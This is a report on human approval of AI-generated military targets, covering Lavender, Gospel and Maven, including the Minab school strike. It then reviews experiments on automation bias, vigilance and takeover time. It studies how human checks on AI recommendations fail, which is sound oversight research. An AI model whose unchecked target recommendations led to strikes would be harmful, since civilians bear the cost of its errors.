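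## AI-generated target lists and the time left for human approval

An officer has to accept each candidate on an AI-generated target list before anyone attacks it, so a human is formally in the loop, unlike when a drone loses its link and nobody can approve its attack. But the officer may have very little to check and only seconds to check it.

### What the approving officer sees

A decision-support system proposes targets or actions but does not use force. To propose people as targets, the software gathers data such as phone contacts, photographs and addresses for a large population. It compares each person with known fighters and scores the resemblance. Officers decide what score puts someone on the list. A reviewer then looks at each name, and others estimate where the person is and how many civilians an attack would probably kill, and decide whether to attack.

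Most of the work of selecting a target is done before the human reviewer sees the name. The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, published a scenario in which a recommendation arrives at 2:47 a.m. with a confidence score of 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, and the legal adviser gets thirty. An ally's intelligence staff, whom the commander has never met, have studied the target for sixteen hours. Even if the score is accurate, six in every hundred such recommendations are wrong, and the commander cannot tell from the score whether this is one of them.

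The reviewer's influence therefore depends on three rules that others set beforehand: the score above which a person is listed, the minimum evidence for an attack and the minimum time for review.

### The officers' account of Lavender

Israel's military has spoken openly about the Gospel, a system that proposes buildings and other sites as targets. By mid-December 2023, Israeli forces had struck more than 22,000 targets in Gaza, and the military said it was using AI to select many of its targets, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023). The military also said the Gospel reduced civilian casualties, a claim critics called unproven.

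Lavender proposes people as targets. Most of what is publicly known about it comes from six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers quoted in +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), a joint investigation with the Hebrew-language site Local Call. All six had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets themselves. The Israeli military disputes their account.

The officers said Lavender rated almost all of Gaza's 2.3 million people from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. At its peak, it flagged 37,000 people. About two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that 90% were correctly linked to Hamas. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the software had picked someone.

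For suspected junior members, the only check left before bombing a house was whether the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women in their ranks. A senior officer, whom the magazine calls B., said the target's voice was enough to tell. He said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

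By this account, the check could catch the software's mistakes only when the person flagged was a woman. Yet B. said the most common error arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man. In the formula for stopping a wrong action, the chance of judging it wrong was therefore zero in these cases, even if the reviewer listened to the voice for ten minutes.

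The list could also grow when officers lowered the threshold for attack, which B. said they did on days without enough targets, while superiors shouted at them to bring more. When the definition of a Hamas operative was broad, the software began to flag police officers and civil defence workers. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender said the training data had also included civil defence workers, which made the software more likely to mistake other civilians for fighters.

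Officers also made other decisions for many people at once. Two sources said the army allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior suspect, whoever the suspect was. Another said that he once added about 1,200 people, on his own initiative, to a tracking system called "Where's Daddy?", which alerted officers when a suspect came home.

### Twenty seconds or ten minutes

The time needed to review the whole list is easy to work out:

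37,000 names × 20 seconds = 740,000 seconds, or about 206 hours

37,000 names × 10 minutes = 370,000 minutes, or about 6,170 hours

Twenty officers working ten hours a day would finish the 20-second reviews in about a day and the ten-minute reviews in about a month. Ten minutes is only an example and may be far too little to establish who has been using a phone. But a large army could have managed even the longer reviews. One source who defended relying on the software said that with a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it". On that account, the 20 seconds reflected how much effort the army thought these cases deserved.

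If 10% of the names were wrong, the list contained about 3,700 people who should not have been on it. This figure is rough. With a sample of 300 names, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate would be about 6.6% to 13.4%, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people. The staff also measured affiliation with Hamas, which is a looser test than membership of its armed wing. The result applied only to the threshold in use when they drew the sample.

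Nobody has published how many of the 37,000 the army attacked. One officer said the mass bombing of junior suspects lasted only the first week or two of the war, which is hard to reconcile with the other officers' statement that blanket approval came after about two weeks.

### The Israeli military's reply

The military responded in a statement, which The Guardian published as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), and in shorter comments to +972 Magazine. The table separates the officers' testimony, the official position and the established facts.

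| Question | Officers' testimony | Military's position | What is established |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is Lavender? | Software that scores people as likely militants | A database that cross-references intelligence sources | It exists, and analysts use it in work on targets |
| Does AI predict who is a militant? | Yes, with a rating from 1 to 100 | No | Disputed, though an officer described such a system in 2023 |
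| Who checks a target? | For junior suspects, someone confirms the sex in about 20 seconds | An analyst must examine each target independently | No public record of actual review times |
| How is civilian harm weighed? | A fixed limit for all junior suspects in the early weeks | An individual assessment for each target | Disputed |

The two accounts contradict each other on prediction, and one piece of evidence favours the officers. +972 Magazine obtained footage of a 2023 lecture in which the head of an Israeli military data science centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," he said. He added that people make the final decisions, and he was describing a 2021 operation. The lecture therefore supports the officers' claim that a system scored people, but not their claim of 20-second approvals.

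Both accounts of the checks could be partly true, because the military described what its directives require and the officers described what they did. The military's statement gives no review time, and officers under pressure could have skipped the independent examination that the directives require. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* says that outsiders cannot fully verify the claims without access to the military's systems, but that the evidence suggests a concern with speed over accuracy. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that four digital tools used in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations. Time-stamped logs of each approval would settle much of the dispute.

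### Maven and the war with Iran

The American counterpart grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began nearly a decade ago to bring AI into its targeting. In February 2024 US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and an official at Central Command (CENTCOM) said computer vision had helped identify targets. Airwars, which monitors civilian harm, calls this the first such public declaration about individual American strikes.

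Besides recognising objects, the present version, Palantir's Maven Smart System, combines radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. According to the Pentagon's chief AI officer, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, it also identifies the unit best placed to strike and proposes how to attack and with which munitions. An officer who accepts such a plan approves several judgements at once. Bloomberg's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that every regional command used Maven by March 2026.

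The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 2,000 within the first week, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). The first day's average of one target every 86 seconds does not measure review time, because many people worked in parallel and planners had presumably prepared part of the list before the war. Reviewing each of the 1,000 targets for ten minutes would have taken 167 hours of work, which seven people on duty around the clock could finish in a day.

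Reports differ on how many of these targets came from AI. The Decoder writes that Anthropic's Claude model, used within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times (2026) reports that Claude "does not directly create targets" but helps to identify points of interest. This distinction makes little practical difference if analysts only confirm the points of interest instead of investigating them as leads.

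Maven's accuracy is also uncertain. According to 2024 Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times, it identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. Those figures are too old to describe the software used in Iran. They also measure only object identification, which was not the problem in the worst known error of the war.

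### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

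American records listed the building as part of an Iranian naval facility. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that an analyst flagged changes at the site in 2019, but the note went unseen because the military's systems did not share it.

The Pentagon has investigated whether software contributed, but it had published no findings by late October 2026. Lawmakers told CNN that a general from outside CENTCOM submitted a first version of the report in April (Egypt Independent, 2026). An official quoted by KEYT said the delay since then was due to the need to examine failures that went back years. *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026) says Bloomberg reported in October that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on 3 November.

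Information about AI's role therefore comes from leaks, and the accounts differ. In March, according to Newser's *Human Error, Not AI, Blamed in Iran School Strike* (2026), former military officials and others familiar with the operation blamed human error. In September, officials involved in the unreleased review gave Bloomberg a longer list of causes: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI. Erfan (2026) repeats this list but mentions only AI in the title, *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general who once led CENTCOM, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

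If Maven recommended the site because an old record called it a naval base, an officer who checked the recommendation against that record would have found no discrepancy. More time would have helped only if the officer had used it to check another source, such as a recent image or the analyst's note.

### When software starts the work

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine, *Joint Targeting*, without publishing it. Bloomberg saw the internal documents and reported on them in June. Under existing procedures, a human operator starts each action. According to Amoussou (2026), in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*, the main change is that the new text envisages systems in which AI could start some steps itself under human supervision.

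Suppose an analyst asks the software to search a valley for missile launchers and gets five candidates. The analyst chose the valley and knows why it matters. In an AI-initiated version, the software might detect new vehicle tracks, open a target file and place it in the analyst's queue without being asked. An officer could still approve or reject the attack at the end, but the software would determine what people focus on. For the preparatory steps, the human would have moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop".

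A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously. The doctrine is compatible with that statement, because AI can start a step in preparing an attack without launching the attack. Without the doctrine's text, outsiders cannot tell which steps AI may start or whether the supervisor must approve each one.

Directive 3000.09 does not cover such software, so it does little to fill the gap. A Pentagon statement quoted in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* cites the directive as maintaining that an operator has always been in the loop, but the directive does not require one. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) argues that the phrase "in the loop" does not help, because it sets no minimum quality for the person's involvement and leaves out the decisions people make earlier. DiNapoli wants the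 Pentagon to adopt meaningful human control as its standard for the whole process, including target development.

### Better information and more targets

Joseph Votel, another former head of CENTCOM, told Task & Purpose that he favours AI in target selection because it can go through huge amounts of data much faster than people can. A well-designed system could also apply the same checks to the 900th target as to the first, which a tired analyst might not do. B. made a related argument, saying that after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

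Hegseth told senators that "humans make decisions" and that AI was not making lethal ones. CNN notes that the law holds commanders responsible for lethal targeting decisions but sets no explicit limits on where in the process they may use AI. This responsibility gives commanders a reason to insist on good evidence if someone investigates mistakes and publishes the results.

Lawfare attributes the problem to the Pentagon's target selection process, which it considers deeply flawed with or without AI. Minab supports this, since the outdated record was years older than the war. But a flawed process does more harm when it runs faster. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI amplifies existing failures and builds them into the institution. If one in every hundred of an office's records is outdated, a list of 100 targets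 would contain one bad target and a list of 1,000 would contain ten, and the office would have less time to find each bad target on the longer list.

A long target list can also make reviewers approve faster. The Israeli officers described becoming less selective, although in theory a long list should make reviewers more selective, because they can reject a doubtful name and still have thousands of others. One officer said that if an attack fell through, they moved on at once, with "another 36,000 waiting", while their superiors kept asking for more. Commanders who judge a targeting office by its output give reviewers a reason to approve. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control.

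### Setting the limits in advance

The threshold is the easiest of the three limits to overlook, because changing it looks like a technical adjustment. Suppose 20,000 people score above a strict threshold and 5% of them are wrongly listed. Officers then lower the threshold and add 17,000 names. If 10% of the enlarged list is wrong, it contains 3,700 errors, 2,700 of them among the new names. Almost 16% of the people added are wrongly listed, about three times the original rate, though the average still looks tolerable. An army could require a senior officer to approve any lower threshold and staff to check a sample of only the added names.

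Requiring minimum evidence is an old idea in targeting. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) describes a 230-page American manual on how to identify and approve targets correctly. For AI-generated lists, the most useful addition may be to have legal advisers ask, as The Cove proposes, whether evidence independent of the AI distinguishes the target as lawful. An age limit on that evidence would address the failure in Minab, and for Lavender it would have meant confirming who was holding the phone.

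A minimum review time limits how many targets officers can approve. Twenty officers each working ten hours a day can approve up to 36,000 targets a day at 20 seconds each, but only 1,200 at ten minutes each. If the software produces more than that, the rest must wait or the army must assign more reviewers. A reviewer can still wait out the minimum time and approve a target without examining it, and automation bias makes it likely that some would.

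The Cove also suggests a second reviewer for the riskiest strikes and, after each strike, a record of the model used, its confidence and the evidence checked. If each reviewer independently caught half of all mistakes, two would miss a quarter instead of half. But two people reading the same outdated entry are not independent, so a second reviewer would probably only have delayed the Minab strike.

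## Experiments on whether supervisors catch a machine's mistakes

Patriot crews and the officers who approve AI-generated targets must both decide whether to trust a computer's output. Real operations rarely show how often they decide correctly, because nobody counts the mistakes that go unnoticed. In an experiment, researchers can plant mistakes and count how many of them participants catch.

These experiments test for two kinds of error. A person makes an error of omission by missing a problem that the machine did not flag, as when the supervisor of a defensive gun overlooks a missile that the software ignored. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong advice when better evidence is available, such as letting the gun fire at an airliner that the software had labelled a missile.

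### A simulated cockpit

The psychologist Linda Skitka measured both errors for NASA with a simple flight simulator. In *Automation*, she describes how 80 students each flew eight trials of just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a moving circle centred, and pressed a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marker on a map. About half had a computerised aid that announced these events and recommended a response.

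The aid handled 88 of 100 events correctly, failed to announce six and gave wrong instructions on another six. Skitka told the students that the aid could err but that the gauges and the map were always right, so the students could have caught every mistake by looking at the screen.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it failed to announce, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, and almost a quarter of them followed all six. On average the students guessed that the aid announced about 81% of events, when it announced 94%, so blind faith in it doesn't explain their errors. But those who felt that it let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds.

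The aid still raised the overall score, from about 84 correct responses to 89. The students gave about 11 more correct responses on the events it handled properly and about six fewer on the others. If each error it caused had done twice as much damage as each error it prevented, they would have been better off without it. An army that tests such an aid only by its average score would miss the errors the aid causes.

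### Complacency after 20 minutes

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh compared people who monitored automation of constant reliability with people whose automation varied in reliability. After about 20 minutes, the people with the constant system were substantially worse at detecting its failures, which the researchers called "complacency".

The effect disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People then detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This supports giving one member of a weapon crew the sole job of watching the automation, but it doesn't show that this person would stay alert through a Patriot crew's long, uneventful watches.

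### Random advice about whether to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports the experiments closest to a decision to use force. In them, 135 people in a laboratory and 423 online played the operator of an armed drone. Each participant saw eight images in succession, each shown for 650 milliseconds with a symbol that marked the people in it as enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember whether the people in it had been marked as enemies or civilians.

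After the participant answered and rated their confidence, a robot gave its opinion. It agreed and disagreed equally often, regardless of who was right. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, and participants did not learn during the task whether any answer was correct.

| | Laboratory | Online |
|---|---|---|
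| First answers that were correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Answers reversed when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct answers after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

When the robot agreed, participants almost never changed their answer, but they became about 16 points more confident on a scale of 100. That agreement contained no information either. A supervisor could likewise become more confident in a mistake when the software happens to make the same one.

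The robot's appearance mattered little. In the laboratory, a life-sized robot had no more influence than the same robot on a screen. Online, when the robot's answer differed from theirs, people reversed 67.9% of their answers if the robot was humanlike and 65.1% if it was a plain machine that displayed its answer in a text box. They were more willing to reverse an answer of "enemy" than one of "civilian", which suggests that they took the simulated killing seriously.

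Holbrook and colleagues interpret the reversals as a strong tendency to trust unreliable AI. But a participant who did not know that the advice was random could have had a good reason to change an answer. If the participant's accuracy is *p* and the robot's is *q*, and their errors are independent, then when they disagree:

chance that the participant is right = *p*(1 − *q*) / [*p*(1 − *q*) + *q*(1 − *p*)]

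If a participant is right 72% of the time and the robot is equally good, each has a 50% chance of being right when they disagree. If the robot is right 90% of the time, the participant's chance in a disagreement falls to 22%, so changing the answer is sensible. The participant's chance stays at 72% only if the robot is guessing.

Participants' mistake was to assume that the robot was competent. In the online experiment, they rated its ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85, although they had seen no evidence of how well it performed. Those who considered it more intelligent also deferred to it more. A crew that knew its system's error rate under similar conditions would have a better basis for deciding whether to defer to it.

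The researchers stress that they wanted to create a sense of grave stakes and did not model real targeting. A real analyst can usually look at an image again, while these participants had to rely on a fading memory of it. The results therefore apply best to an operator who has only glimpsed something and cannot check it.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

A larger experiment, reported in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), included 9,000 adults in nine countries, among them the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's, based on features they could check, such as the shape of its wings and tail. Parts of each aircraft were hidden, and respondents had seven or ten seconds to decide.

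After giving a first answer, respondents usually received advice from a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

Horowitz and Kahn expected people who knew a little about AI to rely on it most, because they would know enough to be impressed but not enough to recognise its limits. They measured AI background with a score that combined knowledge, familiarity and experience, and the results fit their expectation. People with the least background had a 20% chance of changing their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 25% for people with somewhat more background and fell to 16% for those with the most.

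The differences are modest, and the high end of the curve is uncertain because few respondents had a strong background in AI. Only 25 of about 9,000 answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. The curve also includes every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it measures reliance rather than error.

Other factors also had small effects. Harder rounds raised the rate of switching after AI advice by about 3.5 percentage points, and describing the AI as extensively tested raised it by 1.7. Each extra practice round a respondent got right lowered the rate by about one point.

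Most respondents were also bad at the task, averaging 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely above the 2.5 expected from guessing. Someone who cannot tell the aircraft apart loses little by taking advice, so these results are better evidence of ordinary people's willingness to use AI than of how a trained operator would weigh its advice against their own judgement.

### The same test at West Point

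In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point took the same test. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 of the original respondents who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It measures automation bias using only the easier rounds, in which people could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer.

When the AI gave a wrong answer, cadets switched to it in 8.3% of rounds, compared with 18.2% for the public. The 95% confidence intervals, 4.4% to 12.1% and 15.0% to 21.3%, do not overlap. These figures are adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, AI background and trust in AI.

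The percentages probably understate the problem, because they appear to include rounds in which people's first answer was wrong, so they had no correct answer to abandon. During practice, the cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were about as good, the cadets abandoned roughly 11% of their correct answers when the AI contradicted them (8.3 divided by 0.77), and the public about 35%.

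Kahn and colleagues think military education and exposure to AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. The groups also differed in other ways. The public participants came from nine countries and took the test in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, and those who did may have been more conscientious. The cadets were also better at identifying aircraft. The researchers adjusted for this, but they relied on five practice rounds, which are a crude measure of skill.

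The cadets paid much more attention than the public to how the adviser was described. They changed 8.5% of their answers when told it had been extensively tested and 4.6% when told it was still being tested, while the public changed 11.7% and 11.4%. Kahn and colleagues regard this as well-calibrated trust. It would be if the descriptions were accurate, but the "extensively tested" adviser was wrong as often as the other one. Officers who take test results seriously will use a good system better, but a manufacturer that exaggerates its results will also mislead them more.

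### Rejecting correct advice

Supervisors can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. The crew of the Vincennes made this kind of error.

Kahn and colleagues report that people rejected correct advice much more often than they accepted wrong advice, with rejection rates of 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public. These rates are misleading. With 236 cadets, five easier rounds each and a four in nine chance of receiving AI advice, the design would produce about 524 rounds with advice. The researchers analysed 516, so their total must include rounds in which the cadet and the AI agreed from the start. Cadets who kept their answers in those rounds weren't rejecting advice.

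After a rough adjustment, the cadets appear to have accepted about half of the corrections they needed. About half of the 516 rounds, or 258, should have contained correct advice. The cadets kept their first answer in 229 of these and changed it in about 29. If 23% of their first answers were wrong, as in practice, about 59 needed changing. The estimate depends on small numbers and could easily be off by a third, but it suggests that people who resist bad advice well may still fail to use much of the good advice they get.

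The effect of rejecting correct recommendations depends on how often the machine is right. Suppose a system makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. A supervisor who rejects 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones stops 40 mistakes but also blocks 95 correct actions. To block no more than 40 correct actions, the supervisor could reject only about 4% of the correct recommendations.

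### Which remedies worked

In a further experiment with 144 students, Skitka tested whether warning people reduces these mistakes. Skitka gave one group the normal instructions, told another that they must verify everything the aid recommended, and taught a third about errors of omission and commission and how to prevent them. With normal instructions, participants followed 3.84 of six wrong instructions on average. Those told to verify followed 3.31, which was not a reliable improvement. Those taught about the errors followed 2.59, about a third fewer than with normal instructions.

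The lesson about errors did not reduce omissions, which averaged 1.85 out of six across the whole experiment. This is understandable, because a wrong instruction gives the person something to check, but to catch an event that the aid has missed, they have to keep watching everything else without a prompt.

Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction on the screen had no effect. People can follow wrong advice because they never look at the other evidence, look at it but decide to discount it, or look without taking it in. Reminding them to check deals only with the first cause. Alberdi and colleagues similarly warn that, for computer aids in health care, training and new procedures do not deal with every cause of behaviour that looks like over-reliance.

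Half of Skitka's crews had two members, both responsible for monitoring, but they did no better than people working alone. Participants overall followed about 54% of the wrong instructions. If two people each made that mistake independently, both would make it only about 29% of the time (0.54 × 0.54). The co-pilots also had to solve multiplication problems, so they could not give monitoring their full attention, but a second officer in a command post usually has other work too. Parallel trials with two-pilot crews at NASA also found that the bias persisted.

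Holding people responsible has produced mixed results. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested pilots of aircraft with computerised cockpits and found that imposing accountability made no significant difference. Pilots who personally felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this may be because careful pilots are more likely to feel accountable. If so, telling a commander that they are legally responsible for a strike may do little to make them check it.

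The same pilots tended to remember seeing cues that had not been there. A crew asked what was on the screen before a shootdown may therefore answer honestly but wrongly, which is a strong reason to have the system record what it displayed.

Both the drone and the aircraft experiments had every participant commit to an answer before seeing the advice, which might help people judge independently. In the drone experiments, people still abandoned most of their answers when the robot disagreed. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, it is impossible to tell how much worse they would otherwise have done. An early answer does record what the person thought before seeing the advice, and an army could use that record to find out who always defers.

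Explanations of a machine's output can increase misplaced trust when they are too simple or too demanding, especially among people who know little about AI. Citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, Kahn and colleagues write that the most effective designs make users engage critically with the output and verify it independently.

The results on complacency suggest planting occasional false alarms and missed targets in training, so that crews never get used to a machine that always works. But Horowitz and Kahn point to evidence that people trust a system less once they have seen it fail, even if it is normally very reliable. Trainers would need to measure how often crews reject correct advice as well as how often they accept wrong advice.

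### From students to crews in combat

Soldiers may not pay closer attention than students and survey respondents, who risk nothing by being wrong. Drivers risk their own lives, yet some still stop paying attention. In their earlier work on automation bias, which also compared Patriot with Aegis, Kahn and colleagues describe the first fatal American crash involving Tesla's Autopilot, in 2016. The driver had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. Weeks earlier, Tesla's president had tested the system and written, "I got so comfortable under Autopilot that I ended up blowing by exits".

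Expertise does not fully protect people from software's mistakes either. Wrong suggestions make radiologists less accurate at reading mammograms, whatever their level of experience. Military training probably helps, as the West Point results suggest, but those cadets were answering a survey for a small course bonus and were not tired, frightened or responsible for several tasks at once.

The experiments also contained far more machine errors than a weapon that had passed its tests should make. Skitka's aid gave wrong instructions on 6% of events, and the advice about drones and aircraft was wrong about half the time. A crew using a tested weapon might go months without seeing an error. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that people consistently made more automation-bias errors with constantly accurate aids than with aids of varying accuracy. In this respect,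 the experiments probably overstate how well people would catch a machine's mistakes in combat.

The advisers in these experiments gave a verdict and at most a short remark, whereas today's language models can also give arguments for a recommendation and answer questions about it. These explanations could help an officer find a flaw in the reasoning, or they could make a wrong target seem more convincing.

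The results can still give rough estimates of how likely supervisors are to recognize a wrong action as wrong once they notice it. The table's last column assumes that supervisors notice 90% of wrong actions and that 80% of their attempts to stop one arrive in time.

| People and conditions | Wrong advice resisted | Wrong actions stopped out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Students busy with other tasks, normal instructions | 36% | 26 |
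| The same, after learning about automation bias | 57% | 41 |
| Drone simulation, laboratory | At least 42% | 30 |
| Drone simulation, online | At least 33% | 24 |
| Young members of the public, visible evidence | About 65% | 47 |
| West Point cadets, visible evidence | About 89% | 64 |

The drone figures are minimums because they are based on all reversals, and participants whose first answer was correct reversed less often than the others. The last two rows use the practice scores to estimate how many first answers were correct.

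For a busy crew with ambiguous evidence, a value between 0.35 and 0.6 seems reasonable, which would stop about 25 to 43 of every 100 wrong actions. Trained people with one task and evidence they can check might reach 0.9 and stop about 65. If the machine has to wait for approval, the share of mistakes stopped is close to the value itself, so a busy crew would still approve roughly 40 to 65 of every 100 wrong attacks the machine proposed.

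## Experiments on reaction time and on supervising many drones

The estimates of how many wrong actions supervisors stop assumed that supervisors notice 90% of these actions and that 80% of their attempts to stop one arrive in time. How realistic these figures are depends on how fast a person can step in, how long they have been on watch and how many machines they are watching.

### Taking back the wheel

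The best-measured parallel is taking back control of a self-driving car. In a typical experiment, software drives a simulated car while a volunteer watches the road, reads or uses a phone. Then an alarm sounds or an obstacle appears, and researchers measure how long the volunteer takes to brake, steer or press a button. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 such studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, but averages for individual test conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

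The slowest drivers took about 20 seconds to take over because they had a 60-second countdown. In studies that compared long and short deadlines, drivers with the long deadline took 1.35 seconds more on average. People with time to spare check their mirrors and adjust their posture before they take over, so they may be slower because they are being careful.

The table shows how other conditions changed the average time in within-study comparisons. The rows on closed eyes, traffic, anticipation and the type of alert are each based on five or fewer studies.

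| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 s slower |
| Other traffic nearby | 0.49 s slower |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |
| Sound or vibration instead of a visual alert alone | 1.41 s faster |

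The overall average probably understates how long people would take to react in a real emergency. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several test conditions, so many of them had practised. The averages also exclude drivers who never reacted.

### A fast movement is not yet a sound decision

These studies measure the time until the driver first does something, whether or not it is the right thing. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers with little time or a high mental workload responded quickly but dangerously, by braking or swerving too hard. According to one earlier review they discuss, less than 7 seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver to take over successfully, and according to another, 10 seconds is adequate. Ten seconds is nearly four times the average time to the first movement.

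The slowest responses matter more than the average, because they cause the crashes. Zhang and colleagues found that response times varied much more in conditions where the average was longer. In one experiment, drivers braked for a red stop sign after 0.87 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 0.24 seconds. For the drivers with the 60-second countdown, the standard deviation was 9.3 seconds. A veto window therefore needs a larger margin above the average response time when that average is longer.

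### How far driving resembles watching a weapon

The driver of an automated car and a weapon supervisor both watch a machine that nearly always works and must suddenly take over when it fails. One of the supervisor's advantages is that a trained operator at a console doesn't have to put down a phone and find the steering wheel. Research cited by Zhang and colleagues found that drivers take longer to move their arms back into position than to perceive and process the alert.

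But understanding the situation is usually harder for the supervisor. Most drivers immediately recognise a stationary lorry and know to avoid it, while an air-defence operator has to work out what a symbol on a screen represents. Many cars also alert the driver when the software reaches its limits. A weapon that has mistaken an airliner for a missile gives no warning, because its software has not detected a problem. Braking is also usually a safe response, while holding fire can get the crew killed.

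The driving results are therefore best treated as a rough minimum time for noticing an alert and acting on it. A weapon supervisor also needs time to identify the target. Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan write in *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations* that operators have about 15 seconds to reject the computer's decision in Patriot's automatic mode. A driver could press a button several times in that period, but they consider it too short to rule out a false radar target and check by other means whether an aircraft is friendly.

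### The long, uneventful watch

Most takeover experiments do not show how people respond after hours without incident. Zhang and colleagues could not analyze drowsiness or the length of the automated drive because many studies did not record them. These may be the most important conditions for weapon crews, whose watches are mostly uneventful.

In psychology, vigilance is the ability to stay alert for rare signals. Norman Mackworth studied it in the 1940s, when the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could usefully search for submarines. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, and had to report whenever it made a double jump. They missed about 15% of the double jumps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each later half-hour. When they alternated half-hour watches with half-hour breaks, the decline disappeared.

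If a weapon supervisor's chance of noticing a wrong action fell in the same way, from 85% to 73%, the number of wrong actions stopped out of every 100 would fall from about 48 to 41. This assumes that the supervisor judges 70% of the noticed actions correctly and stops 80% of those in time. The real decline could be larger, because Mackworth's pointer jumped about once every two and a half minutes, while a missile crew may wait for weeks.

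These results qualify the finding that complacency disappears when monitoring is a person's only task. Mackworth's volunteers had no other task and still missed more signals as time went on. An army that gives one crew member the sole job of watching the automation should therefore also relieve that person often. Cummings and colleagues mention another remedy, switching the automation off for a while every hour so that the operator has to work by hand. A battery under threat could hardly do this with its real missiles, but it could give the operator a simulated attack.

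### How many machines one person can supervise

Roboticists estimate the number of machines one person can supervise, known as the fan-out, with a short formula:

fan-out = time a machine can work alone ÷ time each interaction takes + 1

If a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 20 seconds of attention, the fan-out is 60 ÷ 20 + 1 = 4. While the first drone works alone, the supervisor has time to attend to three others before returning to it. Some police pilots have approval to fly four drones at once.

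*Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments* (Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues, 2005) presents this as an upper limit for identical robots that work independently. The time a robot can work alone is the time until its performance drops below an acceptable level, so the result depends on what the commander considers acceptable. If a stricter commander wanted to check each drone after 20 seconds instead of 60, the fan-out would fall to two. It also falls in cluttered surroundings, where a robot gets into difficulty sooner.

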